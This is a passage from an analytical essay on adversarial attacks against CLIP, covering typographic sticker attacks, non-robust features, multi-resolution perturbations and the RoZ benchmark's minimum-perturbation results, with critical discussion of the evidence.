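These results do not refute Fort, because the attacks differ. Zhang, Huang and colleagues pushed images away from one prompt without comparing it with any others. Such an attack can succeed by making the image less like "a photo of" anything, and Zhang, Huang and colleagues suspect that these attacks overfit to the prompt's phrasing. Fort's loss compares the target with rival labels, so anything the labels all share cancels out. The 2026 test also counts drops in similarity, which may not change the predicted label.

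As a remedy, Zhang, Huang and colleagues attack the average similarity to several descriptions at once, then retrain CLIP on the resulting images. Average accuracy on attacked images from four datasets was 50.26% with one description, 43.87% with three, 53.21% with five and 45.11% with ten. Five descriptions did best, but these results are poor evidence that the extra wording was the reason. If wider wording made the attacks more general, one might expect accuracy to rise with the number of descriptions, but it varied erratically.

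In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found clearer transfer from broad labels to specific ones. They attacked ImageNet pictures using broad labels such as "equine", then classified them using specific ones such as "horse" and "zebra". Many of the attacks still worked, and more succeeded as the perturbation limit rose from 1/255 to 4/255. This is unsurprising, since an image that no longer resembles any equine to the model is unlikely to be classified as a zebra. The models were versions of CLIP retrained to resist attacks, so the result may not hold to the same degree for the original CLIP.

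*An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (2024) also reports limited transfer in models that answer questions about pictures. Simple attacks carried over to other prompts only to a limited degree, while an attack designed to transfer across prompts did significantly better. None of these three studies measures how often an image altered towards one label receives that label's synonym from a new list, as in Fort's illustration.

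### Patterns that people do not see

The altered image still looks like an airplane to people, but it might contain real evidence of frogs in a form they don't notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that ordinary classifiers rely on such evidence.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the right label:

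E[y · f(x)] > 0

The E stands for the average over images. A useful feature is also robust if the correlation remains positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation δ for each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A feature is non-robust if it helps predict the label but a faint perturbation can reverse it. Fine texture that differs reliably between two kinds of animal might be an example. Training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

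To test whether perturbations contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 training images until an ordinary network assigned each one a chosen wrong label. They then relabelled the images with those wrong labels, so the new training set looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a fresh network on this set and tested it on normal, correctly labelled images.

The new network classified 63.3% of images correctly when the wrong labels were random, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every image in a class received the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled as cats. A network that learned from the visible animals would fail on normal images. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

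Unlike the synonym test, this experiment provides evidence about the pixels. But it used ordinary classifiers, and not every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a network cannot learn the real classes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of weights. Repeating the relabelling experiment with perturbations made for CLIP would show how many of those perturbations contain useful patterns.

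Even a successful attack may make an image resemble the target class only near the end of the network. For *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan attacked 128 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet152 network, with a limit of 8/255. They had trained a small classifier on each layer's output to predict the image's class. The target's probability rose only in the very last layers, while earlier layers still mostly indicated the original class. If CLIP behaves similarly, its final embedding may match "frog" while most of its layers still indicate an airplane.

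People can also pick up on adversarial patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give an image. They did well above chance on most of the adversarial images. This is only weak evidence that the images visibly resemble the objects in their labels, because guessing a machine's answer from a short list is much easier than recognising an object unprompted.

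### Perturbations at many resolutions

Fort's later work changed how the attack represents the perturbation. Ordinary attacks on CLIP produce changes that look like noise. *Ensemble everything everywhere* instead builds the perturbation P as a sum of layers with different resolutions, each enlarged to CLIP's input size:

P = enlarge(P₁) + enlarge(P₂) + … + P₂₂₄

Layer P₁ is a single colour for the whole picture, P₂ is a 2 by 2 grid, and P₂₂₄ has full resolution. The program updates all the layers together to raise the image's cosine similarity to a target text. The last layer alone could produce any perturbation, so the other layers only change which image the search finds.

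The chain rule may explain this. Suppose each value in the 28 by 28 layer controls a block of 64 pixels. Its gradient is the sum of those pixels' gradients. If all 64 gradients are equal, the sum is 64 times as large as one of them, but if they have the same size and random signs, it is typically only about 8 times as large. The coarse layers therefore favour changes that neighbouring pixels share, such as broad shapes and shading, over fine noise.

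Starting from a plain grey image and a text such as "a photo of a sailing boat on a rough sea", the method produced recognisable pictures. Starting from a painting of Isaac Newton, it changed mainly the face when the target was "Albert Einstein" or "Nikola Tesla". Random noise and shifts contributed to these results, as did the use of several resolutions. In a comparison using a text about the University of Cambridge, a full-resolution perturbation alone looked like noise. Adding random pixel noise during the search produced a hint of structure, and randomly shifting the image as well made the shapes of buildings visible. Adding the other resolutions produced a clear picture.

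Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, developed this into an image generator that needs no training beyond CLIP's own. It takes 100 gradient steps and usually combines three CLIP models, though one is enough. The balance of coarse and fine detail in its images roughly matches that of natural photographs. They argue that a single embedding corresponds to both natural images and noise-like patterns, and that the search method determines which kind it produces. They acknowledge that they have no complete theory of why the extra resolutions work so well, and that some CLIP models made bad generators for no obvious reason.

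These pictures support part of the 2021 interpretation because they show that CLIP's gradients contain information about what a sailing boat looks like to people. They don't show that the faint noise on the altered airplane is a hidden picture of a frog, because generating them involved large changes and a search that steers away from noise. The evidence is also mostly selected pictures, without a test of how often people recognise them.

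*Ensemble everything everywhere* also proposed that a model whose attacks look meaningful to people will be hard to attack. Its own defended classifier, a separate model from CLIP, became a counterexample. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) designed stronger attacks that reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%, with perturbations limited to 8/255. Some of the successful perturbations resembled the target class and others did not.

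Without a correction, the generator's search could also raise the CLIP score by spelling out the requested subject in the picture, because CLIP matches a phrase to written words as well as to objects. Fort and Whitaker discouraged this by giving the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight in the target.

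## Fort's sticker experiment: written words against pixel changes

In early March 2021, OpenAI researchers showed that a handwritten word can change CLIP's answer. CLIP correctly classified an apple as a Granny Smith, but after they taped a piece of paper reading "iPod" to the apple, CLIP classified it as an iPod with near certainty. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) called this a typographic attack in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. The attack needs no gradients, and according to OpenAI's blog post about the work, *multimodal neurons*, it requires no technology beyond pen and paper.

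The attack works because some units in CLIP's image encoder respond both to an object and to writing associated with it. One unit responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", so dollar signs can make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Web captions presumably often repeat words that appear in the picture, so learning to read would help the encoder match pictures to captions.

To measure how often such attacks succeed, Goh and colleagues printed words at eight fixed positions on 1,000 ImageNet images. Printing "trash" changed 7.59% of the pixels and produced the label "waste container" on 95.4% of the images. "Meow" produced "Siamese cat" on 46.5%. The researchers had searched for words that worked, so these rates are for well-chosen words. They also used a classifier trained on CLIP's image features, not the zero-shot method.

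### Correct names on all 10,000 test images

Fort wanted to know whether a pixel attack could override a written word. He wrote the ten CIFAR-10 class names by hand and pasted images of them onto the test pictures.

When every picture had a sticker with its correct class name, CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. The stickers corrected all 1,263 of its mistakes, including a frog that it had labelled "bird". Fort then ran the gradient attack from January on pictures with stickers. The attack still changed the label easily, and the pixel changes were hard to see. Even when a wrong sticker had already changed CLIP's answer, the attack could make CLIP choose a third class that matched neither the object nor the word.

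The 100% figure was measured on the whole test set, whereas the pixel attacks are a few examples with no reported success rate or perturbation size.

### Confidence and distance to the boundary

Fort found the result counterintuitive because the stickers had made classification so much easier. But accuracy only records which side of a decision boundary each image is on, not how far it is from the boundary.

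Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, relate that distance to the classifier's scores. Let f_c be the score of the predicted label and f_j the score of a rival. If both scores are weighted sums of the pixel values, the smallest perturbation that makes them equal has size

‖δ‖ₚ = (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖∇f_c − ∇f_j‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

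For the L2 norm, q is 2 and the denominator is the length of the gradient difference. For L-infinity, q is 1 and the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. A neural network's gradient varies from point to point, but a similar fraction can use the largest gradient difference in a surrounding region as its denominator. No attack that stays within that region and is smaller than the resulting distance can succeed.

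A correct sticker increases the lead in the numerator, but the distance grows only if the numerator increases by a larger factor than the denominator. The logit scale multiplies both, so it cancels out.

The made-up frog photograph from earlier has a cosine lead of 0.04 over "cat" and a gradient difference of length 0.05. If the gradient stays constant, the decision boundary is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8 away in L2. Suppose a "frog" sticker doubles the lead to 0.08, which raises the probability of "frog" from 98.2% to 99.97%. If the sticker also doubles the length of the gradient difference, the boundary is still 0.8 away, so the sticker makes CLIP more confident without making it more robust.

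If the gradient difference doesn't change, the distance doubles, but even that might go unnoticed in an experiment like Fort's. With equal gradient entries, the L-infinity limit needed to change the frog's classification would rise from about 3.7/255 to 7.4/255, which is still small. Fort concludes that the correct sticker doesn't increase robustness to pixel attacks, but his examples show only that any increase is too small to stop them. Finding out whether the sticker helps at all would require measuring the minimum perturbation for the same images with and without stickers.

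*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the decision boundary as close to an image in a few directions and far away in most. A sticker moves the image a long way in one direction, but there may still be a short way across the boundary from the new position, and the attacker looks for it.

### Attacks inside and outside the sticker

After conversations with Rohin Shah and Yihui Quek, Fort added tests that restricted which pixels the attack could change. One test used a picture of a bird with a "deer" sticker, which CLIP labelled "deer". The attack's target was "automobile", which reached 98% when the attack could change every pixel and 96% when it could change only the pixels outside the sticker.

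Attacks confined to the sticker did worse at the same budget. In the bird example, some probability remained on "deer", and in many other cases the label didn't flip. In one typical failure, again with a picture of a bird, the target "ship" gained probability, but so did the true class, "bird". Fort thinks the attack had partly damaged CLIP's ability to read the word, so the object counted for more.

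Fort concluded that the sticker, and CLIP's ability to read it, are less brittle than the rest of the image. He also suggested a duller explanation, which is that the sticker is small. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) supports it. If an attacker may change only d of an image's n dimensions, the study finds that success depends on

ε · (d/n)^(1/q)

with q defined as before. For L-infinity the exponent is 1, so an attacker confined to a tenth of the image needs ten times the limit. The frog would need about 37/255 instead of 3.7/255, which is no longer a faint change. Under L2 the exponent is ½, and the limit rises by a factor of about 3.2. Fort gives neither the area of the stickers nor the norm behind the budget, but a penalty of either size could explain many of the failures.

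White paper could also limit the attack. An attack that keeps colour values valid can't make a white pixel any brighter, so about half of the changes that would otherwise help may be unavailable there.

The location of an attack matters as well as its area. *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces $L_p$ Norms of Adversarial Examples* (2020) compared attacks confined to the centre of an image, its frame or randomly chosen pixels, and found that the centre had the most influence. A fair test of Fort's idea would therefore attack a patch of the same size in the same place, once with a word on it and once without. If the patch without the word were much easier to exploit, that would suggest the writing itself resists attack. Fort reports no such comparison, and until someone does one, I would attribute most of the effect to area.

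### Moving the sticker and taking turns

Fort also took a "deer" sticker that an attack had altered towards "automobile" and pasted it onto unaltered pictures. In both examples shown, the probabilities of "deer" and "automobile" rose slightly, but the true class remained the most probable.

The pixel changes predictably lost most of their effect, because the attack had computed them for one picture and the gradient is different for another. The word's failure is more surprising, because a fresh sticker typically changes the label. The attack seems to have made the word harder for CLIP to read even on a new background, which counts against the idea that CLIP's reading is hard to disturb. However, Fort doesn't report how an unaltered "deer" sticker affected the same pictures, so the word may have had little effect on them even without the attack. According to Shah's Alignment Newsletter, the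 sticker results "don't seem to tell a clean story".

In the last experiment, Fort alternated stickers and pixel attacks on a picture of a cat. A "truck" sticker shifted CLIP's classification partly to "truck", and a pixel attack then changed it to a convincing "dog". Another "truck" sticker shifted it back towards "truck", and another pixel attack restored "dog". As Fort repeated these steps, CLIP's answer kept following the most recent change.

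Fort's experiment doesn't establish whether pixel changes or written words are the stronger attack, despite the post's title, *Pixels still beat text*. Each pixel attack starts from the current picture, including any stickers, and continues until CLIP ranks the target label first. Each new sticker covers some of the altered pixels and adds another copy of the word. The most recent attack therefore has an advantage, and ranking the two methods would require fixed limits on both the perturbation and the sticker.

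### Wrong names at scale

Fort tested correct names on the whole test set but showed wrong names only in examples. Wang and colleagues tested wrong names on a whole test set with CIFAR-10-T, part of their RoZ benchmark for zero-shot classifiers. For each of the 10,000 test images, they picked one of the nine wrong classes at random and printed its name at four fixed positions. The attack succeeds if the model gives the printed label.

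Fort compared CLIP with standard ImageNet models that had a final layer fitted to CIFAR-10. The last column below gives the success rate expected from a model that makes the same number of mistakes but ignores the word's meaning. Since the printed word is chosen at random from the nine incorrect class names, such a model would pick the printed class in one ninth of its mistakes.

| Model | Attack success | Accuracy | Success expected without reading |
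|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet50 | 8.16% | 13.90% | 9.6% |
| CLIP ResNet50 | 99.40% | 0.22% | 11.1% |
| Standard ViT-B/32 | 3.73% | 65.12% | 3.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 77.47% | 17.08% | 9.2% |

The standard models show no sign of classifying images by the words printed on them. The printing still greatly reduced the standard ResNet50's accuracy, probably because four words cover much of a 32 by 32 picture. Low accuracy on CIFAR-10-T is therefore not enough to show that a model classifies by the words. The attack's success rates on CLIP do show this, because they are far higher than mistakes alone would produce.

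For the ImageNet version, Wang and colleagues chose names at random from the 999 wrong classes and printed eight copies of a name on each image. The success rate fell to 13.07% for CLIP ViT-B/32 and 40.42% for CLIP ResNet50. CLIP ResNet50x4, the same size as the model that Goh and colleagues attacked with selected words, classified 44.21% of images as the randomly chosen name.

Real handwriting can also cause misclassification. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs of objects beside sticky notes with unrelated words handwritten on them. They had 99 models of CLIP's general type choose between the object and the word. Accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower with the writing visible than with it covered in the note's colour, and larger notes reduced accuracy more.

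OpenAI's CLIP models did especially badly. The accuracy of its ViT-L/14 fell from 99.14% to 40.14%, which is worse than guessing between two options. Accuracy depended noticeably on the training data but not on the number of parameters. Among ViT-B/16 models that differed only in their data, accuracy on the handwritten notes ranged from 68.39% to 91.82%.

### Whether a visible word is an adversarial example

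Fort thinks a sticker "should not be viewed as a traditional adversarial attack", a term he reserves for small changes in pixels. Anyone looking at the picture can see and read the sticker.

Shah raised a different objection, that CLIP may not be making a mistake about the picture. The user asks for one label, but the picture contains both an apple and the word "iPod". CLIP's embedding could represent both, even though no label on the list describes an apple with a note on it. Gwern Branwen replied in the comments that these are attacks "only in the most generous interpretation possible", because better prompts greatly reduce them.

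*Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) tested such prompts on 500 ImageNet images with a random class name printed on each. The simple version gave CLIP two prompts, "an image of" the true class and "an image of" the printed class. The fuller version added one prompt per class that mentioned the writing. Zero-shot results improved by 30% for the smaller CLIP model and 58% for the larger one.

This is good evidence that the embedding retains information about the object. It is less useful as a defence, because whoever writes the prompts must know which word the attacker will use. General improvements to the prompts don't seem to help. Wang and colleagues searched automatically for better prompts for ImageNet, but with those prompts the printed names on CIFAR-10-T still fooled ViT-B/32 on 75.24% of images.

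Wang and colleagues count typographic attacks as adversarial. Someone adds the word on purpose, the object stays the same, and the classifier mislabels it. Goh and colleagues compare the attack to adversarial patches, printed stickers with a computed pattern that makes a classifier output a label such as "toaster". Researchers call patches adversarial even though they are also visible. Typographic attacks only work on models that respond to writing, but they require no access to the model and no technical skill.

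Whether a sticker is small enough to count as an adversarial change depends on the norm. Stickers are large by the L-infinity norm, but the attacks by Goh and colleagues were small by the L0 norm, which counts changed pixels, because they covered 7% to 8% of the image.

Whether the classifier makes an error by following a written word seems to depend on what the user wants from it. The word may be a legitimate clue for sorting pictures by topic, but following it is an error for a robot that has to pick up an apple, and anyone with a pen can cause that error. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) studies typographic attacks on household robots for this reason.

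Fort's distinction is still useful when choosing a defence. *Not What You Asked For* reports that earlier work traced CLIP's sensitivity to writing to specialised attention heads in the encoder's later layers. Attention heads are components that pass information between parts of the image. *Dyslexify* (2025) locates the heads responsible and suppresses them while the model runs, without retraining it. This removes one way that written words influence the label, but it gives no reason to expect protection against a pixel attack, which can work on a picture with no writing in it.

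## The RoZ benchmark: the smallest change that flips a label

Wang and colleagues measured how large the pixel changes have to be, which Fort's experiments had left open, in RoZ, the benchmark that also includes the printed class names of CIFAR-10-T. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that makes a model give a wrong label, called the minimum perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the median for zero-shot CLIP with the ViT-B/32 encoder was an L-infinity distance of 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. One step of an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.0039, so for half of the images, changing each colour value by no more than about half a step was enough. With the ResNet50 encoder, the median was 0.0002, about a twentieth of a step.

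The benchmark covers the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images. Unlike Fort, who used bare class names, Wang and colleagues combined the embeddings of many prompts for each label. Their white-box attacks, all untargeted, were FGSM, DeepFool and two iterative relatives of FGSM. For each attack, the benchmark gives the median minimum distance and the remaining accuracy at a fixed limit of 8/255.

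### Turning an attack into a search

Most attacks start from a fixed limit ε and look for a wrong label within it. The basic iterative method, or BIM, repeats the FGSM step:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

The clipping brings every value back to within ε of the original. BIM is projected gradient descent (PGD) without a random starting point, and the two usually perform similarly. The momentum iterative method (MIM) adds each new gradient to a running total of earlier ones, so a single odd gradient has less influence on the direction of each step.

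RoZ takes most of its settings from *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), which sets the step size α to 0.15ε, so a pixel value that moves in the same direction at every step reaches the limit ε on the seventh. To find the smallest ε that flips an image's label, the program uses binary search, running the whole attack again at each ε it tries. If the attack fails at 0.002 and succeeds at 0.004, the program tries 0.003, and if that succeeds, it tries 0.0025. Eight halvings narrow the interval to 1/256 of its original width. In RoZ, each BIM or MIM trial in this search takes 20 steps.

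*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends running this search separately for each image, because sorting the distances gives the accuracy at every limit. The search relies on the assumption that an attack which succeeds at one limit also succeeds at any larger one. This holds for a perfect attack, since a perturbation that fits within 0.002 also fits within 0.004, but a real attack can fail at the larger limit because its step size grows with ε, and longer steps may lead to a perturbation that doesn't flip the label.

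### DeepFool step by step

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, avoid a fixed limit altogether. Their method estimates how far away each decision boundary is and moves straight to the nearest one. In its L-infinity form, it repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the score f of every label and the gradient of every score with respect to the pixels.
2. For each rival label k, divide its gap to the current label c by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient difference: |fₖ − f_c| / ‖∇fₖ − ∇f_c‖₁. This is the distance to the boundary if the scores respond linearly, as in the formula from Hein and Andriushchenko.
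3. Pick the rival with the smallest distance, and move every colour value by that distance in the direction that favours the rival.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, start again from the new image.

The frog photograph has cosines of 0.26 for "frog", 0.22 for "cat" and 0.18 for "truck". If the absolute slopes add up to 2.8 for the gap to "cat" and 8 for the gap to "truck" (made-up numbers again), the distance to "cat" is 0.04/2.8, or 0.014, and the distance to "truck" is 0.08/8, or 0.010. DeepFool therefore moves toward "truck", although "cat" is the runner-up. If the network curves a little and a gap of 0.008 remains after the first move, a second move of 0.001 closes it, for a total of 0.011, or 2.8/255. These moves only reach the point where the two scores are equal, so DeepFool then multiplies the perturbation by 1.02 to flip the label.

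The method is greedy, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't guarantee that it finds the smallest perturbation. In their tests on two CIFAR-10 networks, its average perturbation was four to five times smaller in L2 than FGSM's. This is partly because they ran FGSM with one ε for all images, large enough to flip 90% of them.

Any successful attack proves only that the smallest perturbation that flips the label is no larger than the one it found. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends running several attacks and keeping the smallest result for each image. RoZ lists its attacks separately, so the smallest median in a model's row is the best available estimate of that model's true median, which may be smaller.

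### The CIFAR-10 results

The "standard" models are of the same kind as in the CIFAR-10-T comparison, and the accuracies are those that remain at 8/255.

| Model | DeepFool, median | BIM, median | FGSM, accuracy | BIM, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet50 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 34.60% | 0% |
| CLIP ResNet50 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 35.30% | 0% |
| Standard ResNet101 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 43.13% | 0% |
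| CLIP ResNet101 | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 45.70% | 0% |
| Standard ViT-B/32 | 0.0106 | 0.006 | 37.60% | 0.80% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.0020 | 0.002 | 26.79% | 0% |
| Standard ViT-B/16 | 0.0026 | none given | 91.30% | 91.10% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.0020 | 0.002 | 30.20% | 0% |
| CLIP ResNet50x4 | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 54.00% | 0% |
| CLIP ResNet50x16 | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 62.80% | 0% |

DeepFool and BIM work differently but give the same median for CLIP's two transformers, 0.002, so that figure is fairly credible. For the ResNets, BIM's median is always 0.001, while DeepFool's is between 0.0001 and 0.0004. The repeated 0.001 looks like the lower limit of BIM's search range rather than a property of the networks, so DeepFool's figures are preferable.

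By this measure, CLIP ViT-B/32 is about as easy to attack as an ordinary network made for the task. For a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10 in the usual way, Dong and colleagues found a median of 0.002 with BIM and 0.003 with DeepFool. Two networks trained on attacked images had medians of 0.030 and 0.037 with BIM, at least 15 times that of the ordinary ResNet-56.

The accuracies at 8/255 are much less informative because BIM brings every CLIP model to 0% there, although their median distances differ by a factor of ten. That limit is about 16 times the median distance for CLIP ViT-B/32. A ranking at one limit also may not hold at another. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, one of the two specially trained networks was more accurate than the other at ε = 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15.

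Changing the prompts made little difference. With the prompts that Wang and colleagues found automatically, DeepFool's median for ViT-B/32 rose from 0.0020 to 0.0023. They attribute this to the image encoder, which the prompts leave unchanged.

### Why a single step leaves so many images correct

FGSM reduced CLIP ViT-B/32's accuracy to 26.79% at 8/255, while BIM and MIM reduced it to 0% and DeepFool to 0.25%. An evaluation that used only FGSM would have made about a quarter of the images look safe.

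For ResNet50x16, the largest CLIP ResNet in the table, FGSM's median distance was 0.001, so at least half of the images are mislabeled after a very small step. But at 8/255 the model labels 62.80% of the images correctly, so at least 12.8% must be wrong after the small step and right again after the large one. The gradient is reliable only near the original image, and a step about 30 times as long as necessary can pass all the way through the region where the label is wrong. BIM avoids this problem by recomputing the gradient along the way.

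The leftover accuracy is not special to CLIP either. FGSM left the ordinary ResNet-56 with 21.6% accuracy, while BIM left it with 0%. Using FGSM can even change which of two kinds of model looks more robust. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) tested networks against changes of at most one 8-bit step. Among models pretrained on a mid-sized collection of images, the ResNets resisted FGSM better than the transformers did, but the transformers resisted PGD better.

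### How steep CLIP has to be

The formula εmn from Goodfellow and colleagues gives a rough idea of how strongly CLIP must respond to the pixels. Here n is the number of values, and m is the average absolute slope, meaning how much the cosine gap between two labels changes per unit of change in one value. Take a gap of 0.04, as in the frog example, and ε = 0.002. If the attack changes the enlarged picture, with its 150,528 values, the required slope is

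0.04 / (0.002 × 150,528) ≈ 0.00013

Changing a single value from black to full brightness would then close only about 1/300 of the gap. If the attack instead changes the 3,072 values of the original CIFAR-10 image, the required slope is 0.0065, or 49 times as steep.

Both slopes are linear estimates, not measurements. The slopes change as the image changes, and the required slope is proportional to the gap, which varies by image. For the snake and turtle in OpenAI's sample, with a gap of about 0.017, less than half the slope would be enough. For CLIP ResNet50, whose median distance is ten times smaller, the slopes would have to be ten times as steep for the same gap.

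### Original or enlarged images

Wang and colleagues do not say whether they perturbed the original CIFAR-10 images or the enlarged ones, so the 0.002 figure may not apply to real 32 by 32 images.

Perturbing an image and then enlarging it produces a perturbed version of the enlarged image, with changes of about the same size. The smallest perturbation that flips the enlarged image's label should therefore be no larger than the smallest one that flips the original's, apart from a small correction for interpolation.

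The slopes determine how much larger the distance on the original would be. Each original value controls roughly 49 enlarged ones, and its slope is approximately the sum of theirs. The size of that sum depends on how far their signs agree, as with the coarse layers in Fort's later attack. If they all agree, a limit of 0.002 works equally well on the original. If they are random, the sum is typically about 7 times smaller, and the attacker needs a limit about 7 times as large, or 0.014 (3.6/255).

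If RoZ perturbed the enlarged pictures, the median distance for the originals could be anywhere from about 0.5/255 to about 3.6/255, by this rough estimate. If it perturbed the originals, the 0.002 figure applies to them directly. Even 3.6/255 would be a faint change, so the conclusion that CLIP is easy to attack holds either way.

### What happens when the image is saved

Saving an image in 8-bit format erases changes smaller than half a step, or 0.00196. The benchmark must therefore have passed unrounded pixel values directly to the model to get a median of 0.0002 for CLIP ResNet50.

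For sign-based attacks, rounding has an all-or-nothing effect. If an attack moves every value up or down by 0.0019, rounding restores the original image when the file is saved. If it moves every value by 0.0021, rounding increases each change to a full step, so the saved perturbation has the same pattern at nearly twice the strength. The median minimum perturbation for CLIP ViT-B/32 is almost exactly at the threshold between these two cases, so about half of the minimum perturbations may be lost when the image is saved.

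This is a small obstacle in practice. An attacker can allow a full step of 1/255 from the start, which is about twice the median distance for ViT-B/32 and about 20 times the median for ResNet50. The attacker can also change fewer values. By the linear estimate, moving 5% of the values by a full step has the same effect as moving all of them by 0.0002, and even fewer are needed if the attacker picks those with the steepest slopes.

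The file must also have a resolution that the system accepts. An attacker who perturbs the enlarged picture can save it as a 224 by 224 pixel file, which CLIP's preprocessing won't enlarge. But if a system accepts only 32 by 32 images, the attacker has to perturb the original.

### Distances for a chosen label

The true minimum distance for a targeted attack like Fort's is never smaller than for an untargeted one, and is usually larger. In the DeepFool example, an attack that must produce "cat" needs a perturbation of about 0.014, while 0.011 is enough to produce "truck".

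The 0.002 therefore does not show how small the changes in Fort's experiment could have been. RoZ has no targeted distances for pixel attacks, and the original DeepFool cannot supply them because it chooses the label itself. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists it as untargeted for that reason. BIM and MIM can be aimed at a chosen label. Dong and colleagues ran both on eight CIFAR-10 models with a random target for each image, but they did so before CLIP existed.

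The same search would work for CLIP. For each of the nine labels, the program would run a targeted BIM at various limits and record the smallest limit that produced that label. This would also improve the untargeted estimate because, as Scionis and colleagues point out, aiming at particular labels can help an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label. Comparing the nine distances would show whether some pairs of classes are harder to confuse than others, which Fort's examples could not show.

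### ImageNet and the comparison with standard models

On ImageNet, CLIP's minimum distances were several times smaller than those of the standard models:

| Encoder | Standard, DeepFool | Standard, BIM | CLIP, DeepFool | CLIP, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.0020 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| ResNet101 | 0.0022 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.0049 | 0.004 | 0.0008 | 0.001 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.0009 | 0.001 |

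Flipping a standard model's label took changes 4 to 10 times as large as for the CLIP models, measured by the smaller of the two medians. At 8/255, BIM reduced accuracy to 0% for every CLIP model and to at most 2.1% for the standard models.

CLIP ViT-B/32 was also easier to attack on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, with a median of 0.0008 instead of 0.0020. This is expected with more labels, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet can choose among 999 wrong ones, many of them similar to the right one, such as other breeds of dog. But for CLIP ResNet50 the median was 0.0002 on both datasets, so the number of labels does not fully explain how easy a model is to attack.

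Part of CLIP's disadvantage on ImageNet may come from how the median is calculated. Wang and colleagues take it over all samples and do not say how they treat images that the model misclassifies before any attack. If these images count as having a distance of zero, they lower the median, and they would lower it more for CLIP. CLIP ResNet50 misclassifies 40% of ImageNet, so its median would be the distance at which the attack has flipped only about a sixth of the correctly classified images. The standard ResNet50 misclassifies 24%, so its median would be the distance at which the attack has flipped about a third of them. Comparing medians over only the correctly classified images would be fairer.

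Other standard transformers are no harder to attack than CLIP. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) tests models trained for ImageNet with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The accuracy of DeiT-B/16, which has the same layout as ViT-B/16, fell from 81.3% to 20.4% at a limit of 0.001 and to 0.3% at 0.003. More than half of the images had a minimum distance below 0.001, much like CLIP ViT-B/16 in RoZ. A ViT-B/16 trained with a different optimiser still classified 26.0% of images correctly at 0.003. Training clearly matters a great deal, and four standard models are too few to show that CLIP is weaker because it learns from captions.

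The CIFAR-10 results do not show a consistent disadvantage for CLIP either. Flipping a label took changes about twice as large for CLIP's ResNets as for the standard ResNets, though both were tiny. With ViT-B/32, the changes were three times as large for the standard model as for CLIP.

### The standard ViT-B/16 that only DeepFool could break

The figures in the row for the standard ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 are inconsistent. At 8/255, accuracy was 91.30% under FGSM, 91.10% under BIM and 91.20% under MIM, which would make this undefended network one of the most robust ever built. But DeepFool reduced accuracy to 0%, with a median distance of 0.0026.

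DeepFool's result must be correct, because a single misclassified image within the limit proves that an adversarial example exists, while an attack can fail even when there is one to find. Gradient masking probably explains the failed attack.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists several signs of this condition. One is that attacks that don't use gradients outperform those that do. In RoZ, two attacks that use only the model's scores left this network with about 84%, compared with 91% for BIM. Another sign is that attacks fail even with an unlimited perturbation. RoZ prints a dash in place of BIM's median distance for this network, presumably because the search found no adversarial example for more than half of the images.

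The choice of loss could explain why DeepFool succeeded. FGSM, BIM and MIM follow the gradient of the cross-entropy, while DeepFool uses the gradients of differences between scores. Large logits can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, as they did in the network that Croce and Hein tested. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) points out that attacks based on score differences avoid this problem. The two query attacks also use score differences, at least in the version by Dong and colleagues whose settings RoZ adopted. A final layer fitted to CIFAR-10 could easily produce large logits if the classes separate well, but RoZ does not report the logits, so this is a guess. Rerunning BIM with the logits divided by a large number would test it.

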